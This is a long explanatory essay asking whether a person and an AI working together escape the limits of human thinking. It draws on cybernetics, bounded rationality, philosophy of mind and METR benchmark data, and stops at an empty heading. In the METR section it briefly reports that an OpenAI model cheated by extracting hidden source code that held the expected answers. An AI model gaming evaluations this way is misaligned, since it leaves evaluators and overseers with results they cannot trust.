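# Can a person working with an AI escape the limits of human thinking? The argument, its premises and how to test it

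## What is claimed, and who has claimed it?

Intelligence amplification is the use of machines, especially computers, to improve people's ability to reason, solve problems and make decisions. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and most of its proponents have claimed only that a person with a good machine does better than a person without one. Some writers go further and claim that a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) working together form a new kind of thinking system, which is free of familiar limits on human thought such as shortage of time, the need for hierarchy and slow institutions. In what follows, *combined system* means one or more people and one or more AI systems working on the same task, treated as one unit.

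An essay by Raymond Uzwyshyn illustrates the claim with a philosopher in a Berkeley café who types prompts into ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The exchange yields "insights neither could generate alone". In another scene, a research director in Riverside gives up the academic essay, whose peer review Uzwyshyn calls "glacial", and publishes on social media instead. Both scenes are part of a story about the quickening pace of discovery, but only the first is about what a person and an AI can find together. The second is about *institutional friction*, the time and effort that approval, review, negotiation, rules and accountability add to a piece of work. The director escapes this friction by leaving the institution, which doesn't require an AI.

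### The argument in five premises

Writers who hold the strong view seldom lay it out step by step, so the version below is a reconstruction. It includes the steps that the conclusion needs, but none of the writers discussed here asserts all of them in this form.

1. *One system.* The person and the AI form a single thinking system.
2. *Human origin.* The limits in question come from human cognition.
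3. *Absence.* The AI lacks those limits.
4. *Transfer.* What does not limit the AI does not limit the whole.
5. *Reliability.* People can trust the results even where they cannot check them.

Conclusion: the limits no longer bind the combined system.

Hierarchy illustrates the argument. Proponents observe that a handful of people can think well together, but that larger groups lose focus and so appoint managers and write procedures (premise 2). They add that language models do not tire, compete for status or take offence (premise 3). Since a large group and its language models make up one thinking system (premise 1), they argue, the group should be able to do without the managers (premise 4), and its decisions should be sound even if no manager has reviewed them (premise 5).

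The argument fails without the reliability premise. An AI can produce a thousand pages in minutes, but if someone has to check them before anyone can act on them, the work still takes human time, which using the AI was supposed to avoid.

### Three claims of different strength

*Augmentation* means the person and the AI together do better than the person alone. *Synergy* means they do better than either alone. The boldest claim is that a specific limit on human thinking no longer applies at all.

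Suppose a person answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and an AI answers 80. If the two together answer 75, that is augmentation without synergy, because the AI would have scored higher alone. If they answer 85, there is synergy. Neither score shows whether a limit remains. A limit binds when loosening it would improve the result. If the pair ran out of time at 85 and would have scored higher had the person had another hour, the person's time still limits the pair.

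The claims grow in ambition, but they do not build on one another. A clerk with a pocket calculator escapes the limits of mental arithmetic without any synergy, since the calculator multiplies just as well on its own. A pair can also show synergy with every limit still in place. Establishing the boldest claim therefore requires evidence about the limit itself, and better scores do not provide it.

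### From Ashby's amplifier to the steered language model

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), worried about the limits of human intelligence itself. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) pointed out that testers found few people with an IQ above 150 and none above 200, while the problems of society and the economy had grown beyond anyone's understanding. He thought breeding cleverer people was as misguided as breeding stronger slaves would have been for the Romans. A workman's muscles supply about a tenth of a horsepower and his machines a thousand, a ratio of ten thousand. Ashby wrote that amplifying intelligence by the same ratio would give the user an IQ of a million.

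The figure of a million is rhetorical, but Ashby describes the mechanism behind it more carefully. He treats solving a problem as selecting the right item from a set of candidates. Producing candidates is easy, because any random source will eventually produce them all, so the intelligence lies in the selecting, which a person can delegate. In his example, he chooses between the only two plumbers he knows, which is a selection of one bit. That choice leads to a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, when his secretary finds the plumber's number among the 50,000 in the directory. He thought that a machine could do the same for an economy. The designer would state conditions, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, and the machine would reject arrangements until it reached one that met them.

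In Ashby's scheme, a person states the conditions and builds the machine, which does the rest without him, so premise 1 plays no part. The design makes the machine reliable, because it settles only when the conditions hold. This suits unemployment figures, which people can write down and measure, but is much less help with wants that nobody can state in advance. Talk of "amplifying intelligence" spread from another Ashby text of the same year, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

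J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist and computer scientist, described a more mundane obstacle in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), which was clerical work. After recording how he spent his own working hours, he concluded that searching, calculating and plotting took time away from thinking. He also blamed the way people then used computers. He gave the example of a commander trying to direct a battle on the usual schedule. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate the answer, but by then the battle is over. Each stage is a *serial step*, which must finish before the next can start, so its duration adds to the total.

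Licklider's remedy was a machine that would do the routine work in real time while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results. He hoped that this partnership would "think as no human brain has ever thought" and process data as no existing machine could. This is almost exactly a forecast of synergy, in which the partnership outperforms both the person alone and the machine alone. He did not predict that limits would vanish, and he thought that people faced different ones. A military commander might have ten minutes to make a decision, while the president of a corporation had time for briefings and conferences and would take up the computer only as a hobby.

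He also expected the arrangement to be temporary. Licklider was willing to concede that machines alone would one day do most thinking better than people. An Air Force study group had put the first militarily significant machine thinking at 1980, which left by his reckoning five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be 10 or 500. (The paper appeared in March 1960. Some later accounts give 1962, the year of a different paper that Licklider wrote with Welden Clark.)

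Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, thought it unlikely that anyone's effectiveness was "intelligence limited" (*Augmenting Human Intellect*, 1962). People get through complex problems in small steps, using language, tools and methods that arrange the work so that small steps suffice. If this arrangement limits people, all of it needs improving, so Engelbart treated the trained person, language, artefacts (physical tools, including computers) and methodology as one system. He gave the example of a writing machine with a stylus that copies any line of an old draft into a new one. Because text is then easy to rearrange, the writer can write down thoughts in any order and sort them later. This makes more complicated trains of thought practical, which in turn require new ways of keeping files, so a change in one low-level skill affects everything built on it.

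Engelbart's group first used Ashby's phrase "intelligence amplifier" as a joke about their own project, and Engelbart rejected it before accepting it. He used it to mean that the system as a whole shows more intelligence than the person could without help, while the person's native intelligence does not change. So *unaided ability*, what a person can do without the machine, is a separate quantity, and amplification as such does not raise it. He attributed the gain to "synergism", which his dictionary defined as a joint effect greater than the sum of the separate effects. (Synergy as defined above is a weaker condition, because the combined system only has to outperform the better of its two parts.) He also wrote that the system's ultimate capability depends on the capabilities of both the human and the artefacts, which comes close to denying premise 4.

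*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a recent review, places these two texts at opposite poles of the field, with Licklider wanting a co-equal colleague and Engelbart wanting a tool. Neither label fits well. Licklider gave the computer a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching and left the goals to people, at least in the early years. Engelbart placed the amplified intelligence in the whole system, which is much closer to premise 1 than "tool" suggests.

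Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had a more ambitious goal than either of them. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. One way was to build an AI. Another was to develop networks and interfaces so intimate that their users would count as superhumanly intelligent. Like Ashby, Vinge saw the natural human intellect as the limit, but his remedy was to build outwards from people, because their brains already embody answers to the hardest design problems. He thought this "a much easier road" to superhumanity than pure AI. His suggestions included chess tournaments open to teams of people and computers, to test whether a person working with a program that already beat nearly everyone could play better than the program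 alone. He also suggested software that would keep committee members' egos out of their joint work, though he thought that in a political meeting it would merely enforce the power of whoever wrote the rules.

Vinge's essay uses an example of the smallest of the three claims to support the largest. He wrote that a PhD with a good workstation "could probably max any written intelligence test in existence", and in the next sentence he judged amplification the easier road to superhumanity. He reported no trial. If he was right, the example shows augmentation, since the same person would score lower without the machine. It may also show synergy, because a workstation of 1993 would have scored next to nothing by itself. It does not show that any bound on the human intellect has gone. Intelligence tests have a maximum score and are written for people who can't look things up, so a full score leaves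 open whether the pair could do anything that no person could. Vinge had other grounds for his forecast, chiefly the growth of computer hardware, and he gave other examples of amplification already at work. One of these also shows augmentation. He thought the computer systems of the day would break under their own complexity without the edge that Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, gave the people who maintained them.

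The forum post *Cyborgism* (2023) applies the idea to language models. It proposes a way to speed up AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, without building AI systems that pursue goals on their own. According to the post, people get stuck in unproductive trains of thought, cannot reset their minds, cannot save a productive state and return to it, and dislike tedious work. It says that a language model without further training for obedience or helpfulness does not have these problems and can write many continuations in parallel, but drifts away from any goal, loses track of long documents and has a poor grasp of present facts. The post therefore proposes that a person steer the model, and recommends a tool called Loom, which displays the model's continuations as a tree so that the user can prune some branches and extend others.

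Here, more than in any of the earlier texts, person and machine work as one unit. But Premise 3 holds only in part, because the AI has its own limits and the person is there to compensate for them. The pruning is also serial, since a model can generate a hundred branches at once but someone still has to read them before deciding which to keep.

### The argument in recent essays

The premise that recent essays state most readily is the first. In *We Are the Last Humans to Think Alone*, a Substack essay, the writer suggests that human intuition and machine processing may be starting to operate together "as a new kind of mind". The contrast is with older collaboration, in which one person spoke, another responded and ideas moved slowly. That is a version of premise 2. But a conversation with a chatbot also goes in turns, and the person's turns take about as long as they ever did. Getting from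 a new mind to a faster one takes a further argument, which the contrast does not supply. Tong arrives at premise 1 by an academic route, arguing that lasting gains come when the AI works as an internalised part of the person's cognition and the two make up a "unitary" agency. It is a claim about where gains come from, and the disappearance of limits is a separate matter. (Philosophers dispute the underlying question, whether a device can be part of someone's mind, under the name of the extended mind.)

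*The Human–AI "Merger" Already Happened*, a LessWrong post by bardstale, accepts premise 1 in full but draws the opposite conclusion. Bardstale argues that language was always thinking through people and that models have only made this faster and more obvious, so there is "no human jailbreak to perform". Moderators moved the post back to draft because they judged it to be direct output of a language model, so it is poor evidence of what anybody believes. It still illustrates that a reader can accept the merger and deny the escape.

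*When everything becomes less hard* gives the plainest version of premises 2 and 3. It argues that written communication is no longer a bottleneck, because writing and reading have become "effectively instantaneous", and that a swarm of machines with perfect recall replaces the rare gifted individual who could carry a project alone. Reading is that fast for the machines but not for the person who receives their work, who needs the text at a suitable length and level of detail. The writer stops short of the conclusion and grants that "the locus of difficulty moves". The essay then turns to the economist Ronald Coase, who explained the existence of firms by the costs of using a market: finding suppliers, negotiating contracts, verifying performance and enforcing agreements. Quick writing may help with all of these, but it does not enforce an agreement.

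In *Cognitive Farmsteading*, Rao describes a different limit, which comes from isolation. He writes that a brain left alone soon loses the ability to challenge and surprise itself, which is why intellectual work has depended on company. An AI might conceivably provide some of that company, which would loosen a real limit without making anyone think faster. This is a more modest hope than the end of hierarchy, and perhaps a more plausible one.

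Hardly anyone argues for premise 5. *What 2025 revealed about the shape of thought* takes the opposing side. It values a model's errors because they jolt the user out of a "fluency trap" and back into thinking, and it warns against expecting hybrid cognition to be "frictionless". On this view, the person's checking is part of the pair's value, and a combined system without it would be worse.

On institutions, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* describes a genre of speculative non-fiction in which artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, dissolves human institutions and leaves only progress behind. This is an unsympathetic critic's summary. In a smaller, more concrete case, a blogger wrote a paper with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, on a way of working that had, in the blogger's words, "never been shown before". According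 to the blogger's account in *The AI Collaboration Paper*, no academic journal or repository would take work that an AI had written or co-written, with one possible exception, which required a credentialed human with an institutional address. The blogger posted the paper online, much as Uzwyshyn's research director would have done. Whatever the paper's merit, the pair had finished thinking and writing, and the obstacle was the journals' and repositories' rules.

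### Why the fourth premise does not follow

Suppose an AI drafts a 300-page contract in a minute, and the manager who is to sign it must read it first, at two minutes a page. Suppose also that the manager and the AI are one system (premise 1), that slow reading comes from human cognition (premise 2), and that the AI can read the contract in seconds (premise 3). The system still needs ten hours before it can sign. Premises 1 to 3 are true in this case and premise 4 is false, so premise 4 does not follow from them.

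The mistake is to infer that a whole has some property because a part of it does, which logicians call the fallacy of composition. Premise 1 makes the problem worse by treating the manager as part of the system, because her reading speed is then a fact about the system. If she were outside it, one could say that the system is fast and has a slow customer.

For serial steps the arithmetic is short. The total time is T = t(person) + t(AI), and driving t(AI) to zero brings T down to t(person) and no lower. Licklider's imaginary schedule takes about a week, or some 10,000 minutes. An infinitely fast computer would have saved the commander 5 minutes and 47 seconds. (Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, is the general formula.)

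Something similar holds for decisions. Ashby observed that when two systems act on each other, the whole can come to rest only in a state where both parts are at rest, so each part has a "power of veto" over the other. He used this to get amplification, since a part that accepts only good states forces the other to keep searching. But a part with bad judgement has the same veto. If a tired reviewer has to accept a result before the combined system can settle on it, the system will reject good results that the reviewer misunderstands, however good the AI is at producing them.

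Transfer does hold in some cases. If the person and the AI can each do the whole of a step, the pair can give it to whichever is faster, and the step takes only as long as the faster one needs. Plotting graphs once took up a lot of Licklider's time, but it is no burden now for anyone with a computer. If the AI took over every step in this way, as a defender might hope, the person's limits would no longer matter, but the person would no longer be taking part, and the AI would have escaped human limits on its own.

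A combined system can also have limits that neither part has alone. Licklider suspected that the most serious obstacle to human-computer symbiosis was the difference between human languages and computer languages, which is an obstacle only when the two have to work together.

A defender can repair premise 4 by narrowing it to a specific limit and a specific task. The premise would then be that the person no longer performs the step that the limit affects, and that no step they still perform reintroduces the limit. This is a factual claim about how people have organised a piece of work. It may well be true of searching a library but false of signing a contract, and premises 1 to 3 don't establish whether it is true for a given task.

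## Which limits are human, and which would bind any system?

Premise 2 is that the limits come from human cognition, and premise 3 is that the AI lacks them. Both are easier to judge one limit at a time. One test is to imagine the job being done by a tireless worker with perfect recall who is a thousand times faster than any person. If the limit would disappear, it comes from the human body and brain. If it would remain, it may come from the problem itself, the physical world or the need to coordinate many workers, and replacing the person would help much less.

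### Four kinds of limit

Working memory is the standard example of a human limit. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at seven items, plus or minus two, though an expert fits more information into each item than a beginner. Lifespan is another limit. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) calculates that someone who reads two books a week from age 8 to 78 reads 7,280 books. William Gladstone, the Victorian prime minister, claimed to have read 22,000, which is about the most anyone plausibly could. Training exposes a large language model to thousands of times more text than that, so for reading, premises 2 and 3 are both true.

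Some limits come from the problem itself and would bind any system. If a letter has burned and no copy or description survives, no historian can reconstruct it, however fast they work, because the information is gone. Other problems provide all the necessary information but have too many possibilities to go through. A few have no general method of solution. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever end. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write another that stops exactly when the first predicts that it won't, and the prediction would be wrong. The theorem also applies to a person working with an AI, unless people can do something that no program can, as a few philosophers have maintained. It rules out only a method that works in every case, and programmers settle particular cases every day.

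Limits of the world are mostly waiting times. A wheat crop takes a season, and a five-year survival rate takes five years to measure, whoever does the measuring. People shorten such waits, usually by changing the process or the question. Plant breeders get several generations of wheat a year by growing it under long hours of artificial light. Cancer researchers may record after six months whether a drug has shrunk a tumour, and use that to estimate survival. The estimate is only as good as the earlier studies that tracked both tumour shrinkage and survival, and those studies took years. An AI that simulated a thousand trials overnight would depend on past trials in the same way.

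Coordination gets harder as workers are added, because *n* workers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Five people make 10 pairs and fifty make 1,225. Some of the difficulty is human, since people forget, misunderstand each other and take offence, but the rest comes from the work itself. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, contrasts two kinds of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand workers could do one each. But when someone debugs a complex system, each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to a person who knows what has already been tried. Extra workers help little with that kind of task, whether they are people or copies of a model.

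Premise 2 is therefore false in general, but it may still hold for speed of thought, the limit that proponents care about most.

### Ten bits per second

The best-known estimate of that speed comes from Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). They looked at tasks where they could count the possible outcomes and time the person. A good typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information (one yes-or-no choice), so the typist produces roughly 10 bits a second. Memorising a Rubik's cube to solve it blindfolded gives a similar rate. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits, and a champion who memorises it in five and a half seconds takes in about 12 bits a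 second.

The count deliberately leaves out a great deal. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key changes the text and so counts as information, but other variations in the typist's movements don't. The senses deliver far more than anyone uses. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites Zheng and Meister's figure of about a billion bits a second for total sensory input, eight orders of magnitude more than the 10 that come out. It also cites an older table by Zimmermann that puts conscious processing at up to about 40 bits a second.

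Estimates of the information rate of speech depend on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) reports about 39 bits a second for sounds and about 13 for words. This threefold difference is small compared with the gap of eight orders of magnitude, but it means 10 bits a second is only a rough figure.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski raised a more basic objection. They argued that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which on their account uses most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. But a person working with a chatbot contributes deliberate thought, so the objection offers little hope of thinking faster.

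The figure also measures how fast deliberate choices come out, not how much thinking goes on. A chess player who ponders for twenty minutes and then picks one of thirty legal moves has produced about 5 bits in 1,200 seconds, or 0.004 bits a second, even though she has thought a great deal. A single choice can also set off a very large computation, as the one-bit choice of plumber does in Ashby's example.

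With those qualifications, the limit looks human. A model that writes 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, at four characters each, produces about 400 bits a second by the measure used for the typist. A faster connection between the person and the model may not help much. Zheng and Meister suggested, half in jest, that typing through a brain implant with a huge number of channels might be about as fast as making a phone call. The slow part may be making a choice, and an implant only speeds up the output of that choice.

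### Simon's bounded rationality

Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, gave the classic account of how people choose under such limits. Economists usually assumed a chooser who knows every option and its consequences and picks the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1953) instead modelled choice by organisms of limited computational ability. In the version published in 1955 under the same title, he called for a rationality that fits "the access to information and the computational capacities" that organisms actually have in their environments. He later called this *bounded rationality*. Such a chooser *satisfices*, which means setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it.

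Simon deliberately mentions the environment as well as the organism. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) describes an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path is complicated mostly because the beach is. Human choices are hard both because the chooser is limited and because the environment is difficult. Bounded rationality therefore gives premise 2 only partial support, since some of the bounds would remain for a chooser with a much larger brain.

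To put numbers on one of Simon's examples, selling a house, suppose one buyer makes an offer today and another will make one tomorrow. Each is equally likely to offer any price between $300,000 and $400,000, and today's offer lapses if the seller refuses it. A seller who always takes the first offer gets $350,000 on average. The best rule is to accept today's offer only if it is above $350,000, which yields $362,500 on average. A seller who knew both offers in advance would average about $366,700.

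| What the seller has | Average price |
|---|---|
| Takes the first offer | $350,000 |
| Calculates the best rule | $362,500 |
| Knows both offers in advance | about $366,700 |

An AI can do the calculation for a seller who can't, and that is worth $12,500. Gaining the remaining $4,200 or so requires knowing tomorrow's offer, which no amount of computing can reveal. An AI could also search past sales records for the likely range of offers, which eases the limit on information as far as the records allow. It could suggest options the seller hadn't thought of, such as renting out the house.

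A better calculation doesn't settle what the seller wants. She may prefer a quick sale to a high price, or not know which she prefers. A longer list of options can even make things worse, because someone has to look through it, and satisficing saves that effort. In *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality* (1976), Simon distinguished a choice that suits the chooser's goals from a choice that results from sensible deliberation. The seller who follows the best rule has deliberated well even if she receives a poor offer tomorrow. AI mainly improves the deliberation.

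### How far does a faster machine get?

Computing capacity is the limit that AI most obviously loosens, but for some problems the gain is surprisingly small. Suppose a charity wants to fund the best combination of *n* projects, and the projects affect one another, so it has to assess each combination separately. Each project is either funded or not, so there are 2ⁿ combinations.

A machine that assesses one combination a second gets through 3,600 in an hour. That is enough for 11 projects, which have 2,048 combinations, but not for 12, which have 4,096. A machine 1,000 times faster gets through 3.6 million in the same hour. This is enough for 21 projects, which have about 2.1 million combinations, but not for 22. The thousandfold increase has bought ten more projects. The reason is that 1,000 is close to 2¹⁰, so

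1,000 × 2ⁿ ≈ 2ⁿ⁺¹⁰.

A machine 1,000 times faster could handle about ten more projects in the same time. A machine that assessed a billion billion combinations a second would need about 40,000 years to assess every combination of 100 projects.

The charity may not need to check every combination. With a method that needed only 2^(n/2) steps, the slow machine could handle 23 projects in its hour, two more than the fast machine can by checking every combination. So an AI that finds better methods may help much more than one that only works faster. But this depends on the problem having some structure to exploit. If any combination could be the best, whatever the others are like, then no method can skip one and still be certain of finding the best. Real projects are rarely this unpredictable, and a charity can usually settle for a good combination, as Simon's satisficer would. Still, no person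 or machine can guarantee the best answer to every such problem in reasonable time.

### Are some truths closed to human minds?

The human limits discussed so far are limits of quantity, such as too little memory or too few bits per second. Some philosophers think the human mind is also limited in the kinds of concepts it can form. Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never give it a grasp of that property. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and he saw no reason to suppose that people can grasp everything.

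McGinn's main case is consciousness. He assumed that some natural property of the brain explains it. He argued that people can't find this property by introspection, which reveals conscious states but nothing about the brain, or by observing the brain, which they perceive only as an object in space. Nor can they infer it from what they observe, as physicists infer particles, because he thought that explaining observations of the brain requires only more physical concepts. He concluded that the explanation exists but that people will never grasp it.

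The last of these steps is the weakest. A scientist can look for a theory that covers both brain scans and people's reports of their experience, rather than the physical observations alone, and such a theory might need concepts that neither kind of evidence would suggest separately. McGinn would say that nobody has any idea what such concepts would be like. He may be right, but for most of history nobody had any idea what an electromagnetic field would be like either.

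Even if McGinn is right, a problem that is closed to human minds may be open to another kind of mind. Against Professional Philosophy (2024), a philosophy blog, quotes Eric Dietrich, who reads McGinn as holding that philosophy's problems are solvable, and indeed solved, from some point of view. An AI might have that point of view. Premises 2 and 3 would then both be true of consciousness, and the AI could give an explanation that no person could understand. The argument would depend entirely on premise 5, since the person couldn't judge whether the explanation was any good.

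The physicist David Deutsch took the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that any being could understand. He reasons that a universal computer, given enough time and memory, can run any program that any other computer can run, and that a person with pencil and paper can follow any program step by step. He concludes that a cleverer being could differ from people only in speed and memory, and that people can get more of both from machines.

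A person can follow the steps of a program without understanding what it does. Someone could work through a chess program by hand for thirty years and never see why its moves were good. Deutsch's argument therefore requires that a human brain can acquire whatever program does the understanding, and the universality of computers does not establish this. Speed and memory may also matter more than Deutsch suggests. At 10 bits a second, a person would need more than 3,000 years to take in a trillion-bit explanation. Deutsch can answer that good explanations are short because they leave out most of the detail, as the theory of gases leaves out the path of each molecule. Many are short, but nobody has shown that every truth has a short explanation.

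Of the three positions, Deutsch's is the most favorable to premise 2, because it treats every human limit as one that machines can loosen. If he is right, though, a combined system can reach explanations sooner but can't reach any that were beyond people in principle.

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, asked what it would mean for a mind to be closed to part of the world. An earlier version of their argument, *The end of inquiry?*, distinguishes having access to a correct representation of something from understanding it intuitively. Physicists can use quantum mechanics to calculate results to many decimal places, for example, but many of them say they have no feel for what it describes. The paper also distinguishes the bare brain from the brain with its tools. Writing for The Conversation, Boudry points out that people can't see X-rays or hear ultrasound but have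 built instruments that detect both. People can keep combining such tools, with no obvious limit. *The end of science?* therefore puts the burden of proof on the pessimists, who should show, for each supposed mystery, that no possible combination of tools would bring a solution closer.

Pessimists can't show that every combination of person and tools will fail, because nobody can survey all the tools that might ever exist. Since optimists can't show that some combination will succeed either, shifting the burden of proof doesn't settle much. McGinn could give a more specific answer. X-ray film helps because it turns invisible rays into a pattern that people can see and interpret. If people lack the concepts for something, they would not know what they were looking at even if a tool produced the right pattern.

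Still, it seems unsafe to infer from the brain's limits that some things must remain mysteries to us. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, accepts that human biology constrains science but denies that this puts some truths permanently beyond human understanding. The point about representation is more useful for systems that combine a person and an AI. An AI may well give people correct representations of things they cannot grasp intuitively, as mathematics already does. Whether that escapes a limit depends on whether the limit is on what people can predict and use or on what they can understand. Writers who claim an escape seldom say which limit they mean.

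### Does the AI lack the limits?

A language model does not get tired or bored, and it reads faster than any person. Premise 3 is true to that extent. But an AI also has limits, some of which resemble human ones.

A model's nearest equivalent to working memory is its context window, and it can take into account only the text that fits there. A window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, or eight or nine ordinary books, and the software has to summarise or omit parts of anything longer. Models also depend on writing things down. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested them on 43 sets of questions without letting them write out any reasoning. Under that restriction, frontier models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were right half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. They do far better when they can write out their reasoning, but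 they write it one token at a time, so this thinking is also serial, though fast.

The essays on hybrid minds tend to leave out the limit set by cost. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used about $2,400 worth of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) per day, up 62% in a month, and the heaviest-using tenth used about $23,000 worth. These are OpenAI's own figures, reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). More than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. This brings back the problem of coordinating many workers, which here falls to one person.

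METR has tried to find the budget at which a person becomes cheaper than an AI for the same result. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spent about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% gain in speed, a figure METR calls very uncertain. Six AI models then worked on the same problem with up to $10,000 each. The AI was the cheaper option only up to a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. Two of the models produced real improvements, of about 1% and 1.5%. Newer models may do better, but for now extra spending on an AI yields less and less as the problem gets harder, and in this contest the AI models reached diminishing returns before the people did.

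The third limit is reliability over long tasks. If a job has 20 steps, each succeeds 95% of the time and the failures are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

To raise the whole job's success rate to 95%, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to people, who get through long jobs largely by noticing their mistakes. If the worker catches four errors in five and gets one more try at each one caught, a step succeeds 98.8% of the time and the whole job 79% of the time.

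Real failures are not independent. METR found that on tasks of about two hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and varied on the rest. A model like that may complete one twenty-step job repeatedly and never complete another. Its average success rate is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will complete a particular job, and repeated attempts help less than the formula predicts.

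METR's main measure is the *time horizon*. METR times skilled people on each task, then plots how often an AI succeeds against how long the people took. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve predicts that the AI will succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80% success. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster.

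Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR measured in spring 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Its 80% horizon was about 4 hours, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by Ramez Naam, a technology writer and critic of METR's chart. So requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts the task length by a factor of four or more. If a model were equally likely to fail in each hour of a task, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would mean about 5 hours at 80% and only 14 minutes at 99%. METR publishes no 99% figure, since measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. But most people would want a success rate closer to 99% before they stopped checking the model's work.

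These numbers are less certain than they look. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are 16 hours or longer. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) calculated that errors in the task lengths might have made the best models' 50% horizons about 30% too high, though it could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. METR (2026) also caught GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheating by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's horizon is either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats such runs, and METR does not endorse either figure.

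METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are still improving exponentially on some measures but remain weaker on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

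Work inside companies is also messier than a test suite. iXBT reports that by November OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Naam calculates that success reaches 80% only for tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the AI's favour, and about nine minutes at Google. He takes this as proof that METR's chart misleads. But part of the gap arises because METR's times are for people new to the project, and Naam himself notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. A task that takes a newcomer 16 hours could then take an insider less than two, which is close to what OpenAI found at the 50% level. At the 80% level, a tenfold correction reduces METR's 4 hours to 24 minutes, which is still longer than Naam's figures but much closer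 to them.

The company figures are more relevant to a combined system because they describe people handing real work to an AI. In those figures, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in about eight months, so premise 3 may become true of tasks for which it is false today. OpenAI's researchers still thought they were better than the AI at choosing which directions to pursue. One of them, who works on the first stage of training, was sure he was better than the AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but not at all sure that this would last.

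## Does it matter whether a person and an AI count as one mind?

Premise 1, that the person and the AI form a single thinking system, draws on an idea from philosophy. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that things outside the body can be part of a person's mind.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers' first example is the computer game Tetris, in which a player has to judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. She can rotate the shape in her head or press a button that rotates it on the screen. If a brain implant did the rotating, its work would seem to be part of her thinking. They ask why the button should be any different, when the only obvious difference is where it is. They generalise this into what philosophers call the *parity principle*: a part of the world that does what people would call thinking if it happened in the head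 is part of the thinking.

The second example concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he hears about the same exhibition, he looks up the museum's address in the notebook and walks there. Inga surely believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers.

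Clark and Chalmers did not want to count every book and website as part of somebody's mind, so they identified four features that make Otto's case a clear one. First, the notebook is constantly at hand, and he rarely acts on a relevant matter without consulting it. Second, he can consult it easily. Third, he automatically trusts what he finds there. Fourth, he consciously endorsed each entry at some earlier time, which is why it is there. They thought the first three were crucial and were less sure of the fourth.

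### Does a chat assistant qualify?

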